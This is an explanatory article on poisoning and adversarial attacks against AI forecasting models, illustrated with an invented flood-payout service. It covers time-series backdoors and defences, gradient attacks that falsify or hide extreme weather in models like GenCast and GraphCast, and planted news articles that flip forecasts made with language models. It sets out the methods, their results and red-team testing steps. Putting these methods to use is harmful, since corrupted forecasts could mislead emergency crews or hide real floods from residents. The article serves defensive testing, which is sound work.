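| Liu and colleagues' delayed attack | The whole archive, because the attacked series vary from one injection to the next | Live readings of the attacked series | Someone who runs both the archive and the data feed |
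| BadTime | All the training data and the training itself | Live readings of a few series | A contractor who builds the model and can reach two gauges |
| GridTroj | In practice the training itself, plus knowledge of how forecasts lead to decisions | Live readings of a limited number of series | A contractor who knows the 60% rule and can reach some gauges |

The shopkeeper with two gauges behind his shop has none of this access. Even if he had it, a fixed trigger would suit him better than BackTime's, which depends on the latest readings, so he would need a computer in the data feed to write it in time.

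All four attacks also rewrite the values that come after the trigger. Anyone who controls a gauge's records can easily do this to a model that forecasts river levels, because the model learns to predict the gauge's later readings. The invented flood model instead learns from a separate record of whether the valley flooded, so an attacker would have to change that record too.

The shopkeeper may be able to get around this by making his two gauges wobble in a set way whenever a flood was clearly coming, waiting for the service to retrain its model, and then repeating the wobble in a dry week. Every flood record would be true. If the archive held only 20 floods, marking eight of them would put the trigger in 40% of the flood examples. A red team should test whether this works. The experiments with the four attacks don't show that, because each one also falsified the outcomes.

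### Training around suspect data

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences made for classifiers and found most of them weak. Some defences discard whole training examples that look suspicious. Each forecasting example contains every series, so the 70% of series left untouched hide the signs of poisoning. Other defences look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, but the model's errors on poisoned and clean examples soon became similar. Detectors that check live inputs for a trigger did little better than chance and increased computing time by a factor of 4 to 100. Further training on clean data helped somewhat, but it requires knowing which data are clean.

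The paper's own defence, TimeGuard, checks each series separately, so it can exclude one gauge's records for a suspicious week from training and keep the other 99 gauges' records for that week. It starts with a small pool of trusted records that have passed two tests.

TimeGuard tests for poisoned data by training a model to reconstruct earlier values from later ones. The attacker designed the false link to work forwards in time, from trigger to pattern, so a poisoned stretch of data should be harder to reconstruct backwards than a genuine one.

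The other test checks for records that resemble each other too closely. Nguyen and colleagues show why a backdoor needs such records, using a simplified forecaster that takes a weighted average of its training examples. Each example gets the weight exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the current input and γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose there are 970 clean examples with a weight of 0.001 each and 30 poisoned ones with a weight of 0.5 each. The poisoned examples then carry 15 of the total weight of 15.97, or 94%, so they largely determine the forecast. If the attacker makes them varied enough that each weighs only 0.02, their share drops to 38%. A successful attacker therefore tends to leave a tight cluster of records, so TimeGuard gives priority to records that differ from their nearest neighbours.

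For each series, the pool begins with the records that rank in the best 20% on both tests. After ten passes through the training data, TimeGuard gradually adds dissimilar records that the model already predicts well, until the pool holds half of all the records.

The table gives the results against BackTime, averaged over three model designs. A larger distance from the false pattern is better for the defender.

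| Dataset | Ordinary error, no defence | Ordinary error, TimeGuard | Distance from false pattern, no defence | Distance from false pattern, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard raised ordinary error by 2.5% on the traffic data and did not raise it on the weather data. On the electricity data, error rose by 14% and the protection was weakest. For one of the three designs, plain further training on a small set of clean electricity data protected better and reduced accuracy less. Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long on the traffic data.

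A forecast that is far from the attacker's pattern can still be wrong. Against a fixed random trigger, the defended traffic models' forecasts were on average 104.7 away from the pattern, compared with 35.6 for Lin and colleagues' clean models on the same dataset without a trigger. The trigger may therefore still have disturbed the defended forecasts, though no longer in the direction the attacker wanted. In a flood service, a disturbance in any direction could lead to a missed flood.

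Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and made the poisoned records more varied and easier to reconstruct backwards. This attack reduced the distance under TimeGuard from 39.3 to 30.6, which was still about twice the 15.3 it produced without a defence.

TimeGuard was also tested against BadTime, and the distance rose from 20.9 to 38.1. In that test, the attacker poisoned the data and the defender trained the model. An owner who receives a finished model from a dishonest contractor would have to retrain it to use TimeGuard.

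Xiang and colleagues measured how much of the BadTime backdoor an owner can remove after a contractor delivers the model. Further training on 5% of the original data, known to be clean, removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset. Training on half of the data removed between 86% and 95%, but this means redoing much of the work the contractor was paid for. In all these tests, ordinary accuracy stayed close to a clean model's, so the owner could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

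### Testing with a retrained replica

A team can test the invented flood service for this weakness in a few days without writing anything to the real archive. To find out who can change the training data, the team first follows one reading from the gauge to the archive and notes every person, account and program that could alter it on the way, including contractors who correct old errors in bulk. It does the same for the flood records. It also asks whether anyone would notice if a reading from five years ago changed overnight.

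The answers determine which data the team may poison. If the shopkeeper is the only outsider with access, the team may alter data from two gauges but not the flood records. If a contractor can edit the whole archive, the team may alter any of it.

Next, the team trains a small version of the flood model on one clean copy of the archive and three poisoned copies, with 1%, 3% and 10% of the days altered. It trains the model five times on each copy, from different random starting points, because errors vary slightly between runs even on the same data, and the team needs to distinguish the poison's effect from that variation. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues' undefended traffic models, which used three months of five-minute readings from 358 sensors, took an average of 36 minutes to train on a server with powerful graphics cards. At that speed, the 20 runs would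 take 12 hours.

A fixed trigger is enough for a first attempt. The team then runs every model on unpoisoned data from a later season, once as recorded and once with the trigger added. The average flood probabilities for dry days might look like this.

| Model trained on | Input without trigger | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 20% | 23% |
| Poisoned copy | 21% | 66% |

The trigger adds 45 percentage points to the poisoned model's forecast. The same false readings add 3 points to the clean model's forecast, so plain sensor tampering accounts for 3 of the 45 points and the poison for the other 42. The team should also report how many dry days cross the 60% threshold, and whether the poisoned model still forecasts real floods as well as the clean one. If it doesn't, an ordinary accuracy check might reveal the poisoning.

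The next step is to test the owner's screening by having someone who doesn't know which rows the team planted run the usual checks on a poisoned copy. Suppose the archive covers ten years, or about 3,650 days, and the team altered 110 of them. If the screening flags 200 days and 44 of those are planted, it has found 40% of the poison and raised 156 false alarms. Picking 200 days at random would have found about six planted days. The team should then remove the flagged days and train again, because the remaining poison may be enough to plant the fault. BackTime still worked after Lin and colleagues halved the number of poisoned moments.

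This procedure can't show that the model already in use is free of a hidden fault, since nobody knows which trigger to try on it. The owner can make future poisoning harder by storing a copy of every reading as it arrives, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later edits. This doesn't catch readings that were false on arrival. For those, the owner could train a second model without the least trusted supplier's gauges and run it alongside the main one. A trigger in those gauges' readings can't affect the second model, so a large disagreement between the two is a reason to check before paying. The second model will probably be less accurate, and some disagreements will have innocent causes.

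The team should label the poisoned copies clearly, keep them off the service's network and delete them after the test. Otherwise, one could end up in next year's training data and plant the fault in the model the service uses.

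## Can changes too small to notice produce a false forecast?

Changes too small to notice can produce a false forecast in laboratory tests if the attacker has a copy of the model and can change many of its inputs at once. Researchers have made AI weather models forecast extreme weather that wasn't coming and miss real disasters. They edited the prepared input to their copies of the models directly, whereas a real attacker would have to gain access to an instrument or break into a data feed.

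The false readings in Colorado and Paris were large enough to stand out from those of neighbouring stations, but in an adversarial input, each individual reading can look normal.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the invented flood model measures each of its 100 gauge readings in standard deviations from that gauge's usual level, multiplies each by 0.05, and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of a flood, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the flood probability. On a day when p is 50%, the log-odds are 0. If an attacker raises every reading by 0.1, the sum rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. That is above the 60% threshold, so it triggers the cash payment. If one standard deviation is 40 centimetres of water, the attacker has raised each reading by 4 centimetres.

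Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If each reading is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the sum typically shifts by only 0.05 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.05, and the probability moves by about one percentage point. The attacker's coordinated change shifts the sum ten times as far, and that ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. FourCastNet, the AI weather model that Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked in *Forecasting Fails*, takes in 20 weather variables at 721 × 1,440 points around the globe, or nearly 21 million numbers. In a simple sum with equal weights, a coordinated change to that many inputs would shift the result about 4,600 times as far as random errors typically would. Real models aren't simple sums, but this helps explain why a model can be steady under random noise and still fail under attack.

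The attacker needs access to many gauges to produce a false forecast with changes too small to notice. The table gives the smallest change per gauge, in standard deviations, that pushes the invented forecast to 60%.

| Forecast without attack | All 100 gauges | 10 gauges | 2 gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

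If the shopkeeper could alter only the two gauges behind his shop, he would have to raise each reading by more than 1.5 metres on a day when the forecast would otherwise be 50%. The checks on each gauge have a fair chance of catching this kind of ordinary sensor tampering. Someone who can edit the whole data feed can produce the same effect with changes of about 3 centimetres, which are small enough to hide.

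In general, the attacker chooses a change δ to the input x that minimises ‖f(x + δ) − t‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here f is the model, t is the forecast the attacker wants, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The double bars denote size, which for the input can be the largest change to any one value or the combined size of all the changes. An attacker who only needs to trigger a payment has an easier problem, because any forecast of 60% or more will do.

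In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the distance to the target. The attacker then moves every input a little in the direction that reduces the distance, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats the process with a new gradient, often 1,000 times or more. Taking one large step is much faster but usually works less well, because the gradient changes along the way.

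### The attack on GenCast

GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the recent state of the atmosphere, to produce a forecast for the next time step. That forecast becomes part of the input for the time step after that. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast, so a set of runs shows how uncertain the weather is.

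*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) presents an attack on the weather model GenCast. The attacker tries to make GenCast predict a false extreme event at a chosen place or miss a real one. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can alter its input, the gridded estimate of the atmosphere produced by data assimilation. The attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. Imgrund and colleagues compare this to tampering with the data from one meteorological satellite, when modern forecasting uses nearly a hundred satellites and many other sources.

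The diffusion process makes the gradient slow to calculate. If a model took 20 noise-removal steps for each half-day of forecast, a five-day forecast would involve 200 passes through the network, and the attacker would have to trace the effect of each input back through all of them. The process also starts from random noise, and a change that works for one start may fail for another. Imgrund and colleagues therefore searched for the change using an approximation of the diffusion process that takes less computation.

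The attack, tested at 100 populated sites, produced false forecasts of extreme wind, temperature and rain. It also removed three historical disasters from the forecasts. Detectors caught at most about 3% of the attacks, even under conditions ideal for the defender.

The concealed disasters are the more worrying result for a flood service, because a missed flood leaves people in their homes.

### What a real attacker would still need

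The attack on GenCast requires the model's parameters. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that a black-box attack with 1,000 queries would take about 500 days at two queries a day, because a weather service issues forecasts on a fixed schedule. An attacker with a copy of the model avoids this wait, and copies are easy to get. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) lists GenCast, GraphCast (also from Google DeepMind), FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora among the models whose developers have published the parameters.

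If a weather service retrains a published model on its own data and keeps the new version private, an attacker has only the original to work with. An attack planned on one model can still work on another, but Deng and colleagues leave the question of whether this happens with weather models to future work. Keeping the retrained version private gives some protection, but the service would need to test it before relying on it.

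The attack also alters the assimilated grid, whereas a hacked satellite would deliver raw observations. An attacker using a satellite would have to work out which false observations produce the intended grid after assimilation, which requires a good copy of the assimilation system as well as the forecasting model. Someone who breaks into the weather service's own computers could edit the grid directly. Arif and colleagues cite a September 2014 attack that compromised four websites of the US weather agency NOAA and temporarily disrupted its satellite images. Outsiders have therefore got into such an agency, but disrupting a feed is much easier than inserting a precisely calculated change.

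An attacker who wants to mislead people for days has to repeat the attack whenever new observations arrive, because forecasters will become suspicious if a false hurricane appears in one forecast and vanishes from the next. If each attack independently has a 3% chance of being caught, the chance of at least one detection over ten updates is about 26%. A single false forecast is enough to trigger a payout from the invented flood service, because it pays the first time the forecast reaches 60%. To conceal a flood, however, the attacker would have to keep every forecast below 60% until the water arrived.

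Imgrund and colleagues called for a delay in deploying such models, and in April 2025 they wrote that they had begun to disclose the problem to the GenCast team. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had been issuing operational forecasts from its own AI model since February 2025. It kept its physics-based model running alongside, so forecasters can compare the two.

### Changing the forecast for one city

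A false forecast for one city is less convincing if the forecast also changes on the other side of the continent. FABLE, the attack by Deng, Galib and colleagues, is designed to change the forecast at a chosen place while leaving the rest unchanged and preserving the way nearby places and successive days resemble each other. Deng and colleagues argue that attacks confined to a patch of the map, including the one on GenCast, may leave a break at the patch's edge.

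FABLE splits the input into broad patterns and fine detail with a wavelet transform, which works with sums and differences of neighbouring values. If two neighbouring temperatures are 10 °C and 12 °C, their average is 11 °C and their difference is 2 °C. Changing them to 9.9 °C and 12.1 °C raises the difference to 2.2 °C but keeps the average. FABLE applies the transform across latitude, longitude and time, and puts more of the change into the fine detail, where it disturbs the overall weather pattern less.

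Deng and colleagues tested FABLE on two models. For temperature in North America, they tried to shift the five- or six-day forecasts for ten US cities by 9 to 10 °C. For rainfall, they tried to turn ordinary forecasts into extreme ones and the reverse. The table compares FABLE with ALA, a gradient attack from research on renewable energy forecasts, and with the best of many random changes. The errors are distances from the attacker's target on a standardised scale, so lower is better for the attacker.

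| Forecast | Where | FABLE | ALA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | At the chosen city | 0.37 | 0.36 | 2.22 |
| Temperature | Everywhere else | 1.31 | 2.40 | 287.92 |
| Rainfall | At the chosen city | 69.37 | 63.04 | 69.03 |
| Rainfall | Everywhere else | 60.93 | 146.83 | 5,143.47 |

FABLE came about as close to the temperature target as ALA did and disturbed the forecast less outside the target area. On a global temperature dataset, though, FABLE's error outside that area was larger than ALA's (21.6 versus 14.5).

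The attacks on rainfall forecasts mostly failed. FABLE missed the target by slightly more than random noise did, and the best of the other attacks did only 9% better than noise. This is somewhat reassuring for a flood service that relies on rainfall forecasts. But the test measured how far the forecast was from a particular target, and some targets were as high as the wettest reading in the dataset. An attacker who only needs the forecast to pass a threshold might do better.

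The changes to the input were small on average, but some may have been large. In the global temperature data, they averaged about 0.18 °C. The attack could change any single value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than 50 °C in that dataset because it covers everything from the poles to the tropics. A team should therefore report both the average and the largest change.

### Limits that make a change look natural

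Arif and colleagues built an attack called WAAPO that limits its changes in four ways. It may change only certain weather variables, only in a certain region, only within realistic values, and only smoothly, so that no visible patch appears on the map. The first two limits are strict, because the method sets changes to any other variable or region to zero. For the other two, it adds penalties to the distance it tries to minimise.

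Arif and colleagues first put no limits on the attack, which pushed the model's 24-hour forecast towards the conditions expected at 120 hours. The resulting temperature map resembled the false target more than the true weather. Changing only the temperature two metres above the ground gave a similar result, even though wind and pressure, which are related to temperature, stayed the same. When the attack could change temperature only over South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions.

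The developers of FourCastNet added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every input and found that the average forecast hardly changed. Arif and colleagues report that WAAPO's changes were smaller than this noise, with a combined size of 0.565 times the noise for the worldwide temperature attack and 0.105 times for the South American one. These ratios make the changes look smaller than they were, because the noise covered all 20 variables across the globe, while the attacks changed only one variable, and the regional attack changed it at only 60,000 points. The changes work out to about 0.76 standard deviations per altered value worldwide and 0.59 in South America, roughly twice the noise level or more. A fairer baseline would add random noise of the same size to the same values.

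### Moving a storm's track

People usually act on something derived from a weather forecast, such as a storm track. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) attacked storm tracks with a method called Cyc-Attack. They used GraphCast to forecast the weather and TempestExtremes, a rule-based program, to find tropical cyclones in the forecast. The program finds points of low pressure with a warm core, applies conditions such as a minimum wind speed, and joins the points into a track.

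Fixed rules are difficult to attack with gradients, because a small change in wind usually has no effect on the track until it crosses a limit. The method gets around this in four steps:

1. The attacker trains a neural network to imitate the tracking program. Cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map, so the training marks a small area around each storm, which gives the network more to learn from.
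2. The attacker uses the network to find an altered forecast in which the program would see the desired track.
3. The attacker searches for a change to GraphCast's input that produces roughly that forecast.
4. The attacker refines the input until the track is as close as possible to the target.

Anyone who can alter the forecast before the tracking program reads it can use the second step alone as an attack. Across ten major storms, this succeeded for 75% of the target tracks, while changing GraphCast's input succeeded for 65%. An attack counted as successful if at least half of the positions along the target track had a match within two degrees, or about 220 kilometres. That margin is wide for targeting a single town, but an attack this accurate may still be enough to send emergency crews to the wrong stretch of coast.

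Moving a storm a long way was difficult. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, altering the input worked when the target track was on average 180 or 240 kilometres from the original forecast, but failed at 480 and 755 kilometres. GraphCast produces 38 forecast steps, covering nine and a half days, from two snapshots of the atmosphere, so the attacker has little control over the later part of the track.

Even at 755 kilometres, the attack erased the original track. Deng and colleagues also succeeded when they tried only to remove Zeta from the forecast. In this case, hiding a real storm was easier than inventing one far away. The hypothetical flood service should therefore test for missed floods at least as carefully as for false alarms.

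These changes could also be large. They averaged 0.05 standard deviations, but a single value could move by up to three. Wind and sea-level pressure stayed within the range of past storms, but the heights of some upper-air pressure levels did not. At one level, the highest value was equivalent to about 430 metres above the maximum in the comparison data. A simple range check might have flagged those inputs, and Deng and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit would keep the values realistic.

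### Why the damage varies between forecasts

River and traffic forecasts often come from much smaller models than GenCast. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied a model called Spacetime. It keeps a state, which is a summary of past readings, and updates it with each new reading. In the paper, the attacker can change the recent readings by any amount that doesn't set off an anomaly detector. The detector compresses the readings, reconstructs them and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor.

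The table gives the average forecast error on three public datasets, each in its own units. The last two columns are for a model that Anand and Pappas trained further on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers, a defence called adversarial training.

| Dataset | Original model, clean input | Original model, attacked | After adversarial training, clean input | After adversarial training, attacked |
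|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

The attack raised the original model's error almost sixfold on traffic, by 14% on river flow and by 0.3% on births, so a team can't assume that a result from traffic data applies to a river. Part of the difference may come from the detector, because the alarm limit was 1.8 for traffic and 0.9 for river flow, and a higher limit lets the attacker make larger changes without setting off the alarm. The 14% rise on river flow may also partly reflect which days were in the test. In a second river test with another detector, the error under a gradient attack was 8.89, lower than the 10.62 reported for clean input.

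Anand and Pappas also worked out what makes such a model sensitive. In a simplified version, the forecast is y = Hu, where u is the list of recent readings and H is a matrix. A change ε to the readings shifts the forecast by Hε, and the largest possible shift for a change of size 1 is the largest singular value of H. The model feeds each step of its forecast into the next, so H contains repeated multiplication. An error multiplied by 1.05 at each step more than quadruples in 30 steps, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to about a fifth of its size. In experiments on a noisy sine wave, the damage grew as the model forecast further ahead and as it used more past readings. A flood service that forecasts two days ahead may therefore be less exposed than one that forecasts ten days ahead.

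Their last attack needs no access to the model. It relies on the forecast rising roughly in proportion to the recent readings, and on an alarm that sounds only when the forecast is off by more than a set amount. In a made-up example, a model correctly forecasts that a river will be at 2.1 metres tomorrow, and the alarm allows an error of up to 0.3 metres. An attacker who multiplies all the recent readings by 1.13 raises the forecast to about 2.37 metres, an error of 0.27 metres, without setting off the alarm.

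This crude attack did more damage than the gradient attack on all three datasets. Under the same detector, it produced an error of 0.26 on traffic, compared with 0.07 for the gradient attack, and 922 on births, compared with 380. The attacker has to know the alarm limit and have a good idea of the coming values, which is realistic for an insider or anyone with a decent forecast. The change to the readings may also be large enough for other checks to detect.

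### Which defences help

Adversarial training gave little protection in the tests by Anand and Pappas. On traffic, it reduced the error under attack by 5% and raised the ordinary error by about as much. On river flow, it reduced the error under attack by 16%, but only because the trained model was better at forecasting, with an ordinary error 31% lower. The attack added 1.44 to the original river-flow model's error and 2.75 to the trained model's. An owner should check how much error the attack adds, because the total error can fall even when the model has become easier to attack.

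Screening the input can work if the false alarms are tolerable. Deng, Galib and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors on FABLE's changes to global temperature data. The detectors caught 7%, 53% and 95% of the attacked inputs, but about a third of the third detector's alarms were false. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the third detector flagged about half of the clean ones, and the first two flagged about 4% and 30%. In a flood service, each of the three would either miss most attacks or raise too many false alarms for the staff to handle.

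In the storm-track study, a detector set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs caught 30% of the altered ones. After Deng, Santos and colleagues adjusted it using examples of their own attack, it caught 80%. At a stricter setting that flags 2% of ordinary inputs, detection rose from 10% to 70%, and at 1% it stayed at zero. These rates come from only ten storms. The detector was also tested on the same attack used to adjust it, so a new method might get past it. A service that ran four forecasts a day at the 5% setting would get a false alarm about every five days.

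Comparing the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model is a stronger defence, because the physics-based model calculates the weather from equations and is unlikely to share the AI model's learned mistakes. The comparison doesn't catch everything, because the real atmosphere also magnifies small differences, so some small changes would alter any good forecast. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses GenCast to look for changes that would alter rainfall, separates physically plausible variations in the atmosphere from changes that exploit a model's artefacts. If an attacker finds a false input of the plausible kind, both models may produce similar false forecasts.

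To catch concealed floods, the flood service has to run both the AI model and the physics-based model every day and investigate large gaps in either direction. Suppose it runs the physics-based model only to confirm an alarm. If the AI model forecasts 64% and the physics-based model 41%, the duty officer has a reason to hold the payment. But if an attacker has lowered the AI model's forecast for a real flood to 12%, there is no alarm, so nobody runs the physics-based model, which would have forecast 70%. Running both models every day takes more computing time, and the owner gives up some of the speed that made the AI model attractive.

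Securing the data sources addresses the problem earlier. Digital signatures make it harder to alter a supplier's readings in transit, and strict limits on who can edit the assimilated grid protect the point the researchers attacked. Neither measure helps if the supplier is dishonest or an attacker controls the instrument. The service could give less weight to suppliers it can't verify, but its forecasts would be less accurate wherever one of them has the only gauge.

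The flood service could also require two consecutive forecasts above 60% before it pays. An attacker would then have to succeed twice, with new observations arriving in between. This would delay payment by one forecast cycle, which may be acceptable four days before a flood but not one day before.

### Measuring the smallest change that matters

A team should begin by testing random noise on the replica. It adds random errors of a fixed size to the gauges that the threat model allows the attacker to change, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times for each day of recorded data. If this noise pushes many forecasts across 60%, the service is unreliable even without an attacker. If it doesn't, the team has a baseline for judging the attack.

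Next, the team replaces the random errors with optimised ones of the same size in the same gauges. If it has the model file, it can use gradients to find these errors. Some flood models, such as those built from decision trees, have no usable gradient, so the team has to query the replica instead. The 500-day estimate doesn't apply, because a replica can answer 1,000 queries as fast as the computer can run them. An insider who has copied the model has the same advantage.

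The team can find the smallest effective change by repeatedly halving the interval. If a change of 8 centimetres per gauge crosses the threshold and 4 doesn't, it tries 6. The results for dry days in the invented service might look like this.

| Largest change to any gauge | Days that cross 60% with random noise | Days that cross 60% with optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0% | 1% |
| 4 cm | 0% | 9% |
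| 10 cm | 1% | 31% |

The owner can compare these sizes with the gauges' normal error. If the gauges are accurate to about a centimetre, a change of 4 centimetres at one gauge may look unremarkable, but the same shift at all 100 would show up in their average. The team should therefore run the altered readings through the usual quality control and assimilation, and count only the attacks that pass both. It should also round the readings as the real gauges do, since a gauge that reports whole centimetres can't report a change of 3 millimetres. Running the search in reverse, on days before real floods, gives the smallest change that keeps the forecast below 60%.

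A failed search is weak evidence that the system is safe. On the ten major storms, the adapted ALA attack steered GraphCast to only 4% of the target tracks, while Cyc-Attack steered it to 65%. A team that tried only ALA would have concluded that the forecasts were hard to manipulate. It helps to use at least two methods, start each search from several random points, and give the search plenty of time on days when the forecast is already close to 60%.

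The team can then test how much the attacker needs to know. It trains a substitute model on public river records, calculates the changes on that model, and applies them to the replica without looking at the real parameters. If 31% of dry days cross the threshold with full knowledge and 2% with the substitute, keeping the model file private is worth some effort. If 25% cross with the substitute, secrecy adds little protection, and the owner's money is better spent on checking the data.

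## Can a false news article mislead a forecaster built on a language model?

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, often reverses its forecast after reading one false news article. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this on hundreds of questions about real events. The attacker needs only a place to publish, not access to a gauge, the training data or a copy of the model.

If the invented flood service used a language model to check the news for things its gauges can't measure, such as an upcoming release of water from a dam upstream, the shopkeeper could attack it by writing a false report of a release.

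### From a question to a probability

Suppose the question is whether the valley will flood by Friday. A typical forecaster of this kind works as follows:

1. The language model writes several search queries.
2. A search program returns the articles that best match them, from an archive or the open web.
3. The model rates each article's relevance to the question and drops those with low ratings.
4. It summarises the remaining articles.
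5. It writes out reasons for and against, and gives a probability. The system repeats this step several times and takes the median.

None of these steps checks whether an article is true. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems, has published the prompt its own bots use. The prompt presents the news summary as the work of a research assistant. It includes instructions to consider the time left, the status quo, and how each outcome could come about, but none to question the news.

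These systems now come close to professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and neither was statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another public test called ForecastBench, concluded in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). These results give an agency a reason to use such a forecaster, but they don't measure how well it resists planted news.

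### What planted articles did to 500 forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) studied an attacker who can publish articles but can't see the model, the search program or the queries. They used a language model to write news articles of 350 to 500 words that supported a chosen answer without mentioning the question, probabilities or betting.

The test used 500 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known, of which 15% had turned out "yes". The forecasters could search an archive of English news, which held 17.4 million articles from about 10,600 publishers. To keep them from seeing later news, Lu and Zhang limited each search to articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. They used the crawl date because the dates printed on the articles, which ranged from 1995 to 2029, were unreliable.

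The experiment used three forecasters, all built on small open models. The first was a standard forecaster using Qwen. The second was a cautious version of the first that kept fewer articles and was told to rely on how often such events usually happen. The third used Hermes, a model from a different family.

Adding any article can move a forecast, so Lu and Zhang also ran each forecaster with five balanced articles on the same topic. The table shows the effect of five articles that supported "yes". The flip rate is the share of forecasts below 50% that rose above 50%. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

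| Forecaster | Average shift, false articles | Average shift, balanced articles | Flip rate, false articles | Flip rate, balanced articles | Brier score before and after false articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Qwen) | +21.5 points | +3.6 points | 74% | 30% | 0.250 → 0.451 |
| Cautious (Qwen) | +29.0 points | +7.0 points | 77% | 23% | 0.184 → 0.432 |
| Hermes | +15.7 points | +2.9 points | 76% | 32% | 0.226 → 0.367 |

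The false articles raised the probability by 13 to 22 percentage points more than the balanced articles did. For the standard forecaster, one false article flipped 56% of the forecasts and ten flipped 89%. One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025, which it did not. Five false reports about missing reserves and similar problems raised the forecast from 15% to 95%.

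False articles supporting "no" slightly reduced the cautious forecaster's error, from 0.184 to 0.177, because 85% of the questions had resolved "no". When Lu and Zhang instead used false articles to push each forecast away from the side it originally favored, the error rose to 0.372, about twice the error without false articles.

The forecasters were weak even before the attack. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. A better forecaster might have given less weight to a single alarming report.

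### Why a stricter filter can help the attacker

Suppose a search returns 20 articles, two of which are planted, so 10% of the evidence is false. If a strict filter keeps only the five most relevant articles and both planted ones are among them, the false share rises to 40%, because the filter removed only genuine articles.

The forecasters tend to keep planted articles because the attacker writes them to answer the question, while most real news only touches on it. On a scale from 1 to 6, the model rated the planted articles 5.8 for relevance on average and the real ones 3.4. The standard forecaster kept up to ten articles, about 4.1 of them planted, and the cautious one kept up to five, about 3.7 of them planted. The cautious forecaster was more accurate than the standard one without an attack, but the false articles shifted its forecasts more.

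The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the cautious forecaster also had different instructions. A team that wants to know whether its own filter helps the attacker should change only the filter.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang attributed the same articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or the archive's most frequent outlets, and the average shift was between 21 and 22 points each time.

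### The same attack on more capable systems

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested eight forecasting systems with five more capable models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Five of the systems search once and make one forecast, and another takes the median of eight forecasts. The other two are re-creations of leading systems that run many searches. The AIA Forecaster uses ten AI agents and a supervisor, and xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts. The questions covered 183 stock movements and 308 prediction-market bets on sports, politics and the economy.

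Zhang and Stadie first placed one false article above the other material the model read. Among the forecasts that had disagreed with the article, 82% of those on stocks and 74% of those on market questions switched to agree with it. The rate was highest for politics, at 88%, and lowest for sports, at 51%. Random variation explains only part of this, since 17% of the stock forecasts also switched when the same system ran again without the article. A genuine news article in the same position changed 22% of decisions on stocks, while the false one changed 64%.

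They then added the article to the archive and let each system search on its own. The table compares the two systems that search many times with one that searches once. "Found" is the share of runs in which the search returned the false article, and "switched" is the share of opposing forecasts that changed to agree with it.

| Questions | One search: found | One search: switched | AIA: found | AIA: switched | Grok: found | Grok: switched |
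|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economy | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

Searching widely makes these systems good forecasters but also likely to find the false article, though the other articles they read weaken its effect. On stocks, much of the one-search system's 33% switch rate is random variation, because about 20% of its opposing forecasts switched even when the search missed the article.

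The archives held only 2,900 to 4,500 short passages each, so a search of the whole web might find a planted article less often. But a large archive does not guarantee safety, because Lu and Zhang's search returned 84% of the articles planted in an archive of 17.4 million.

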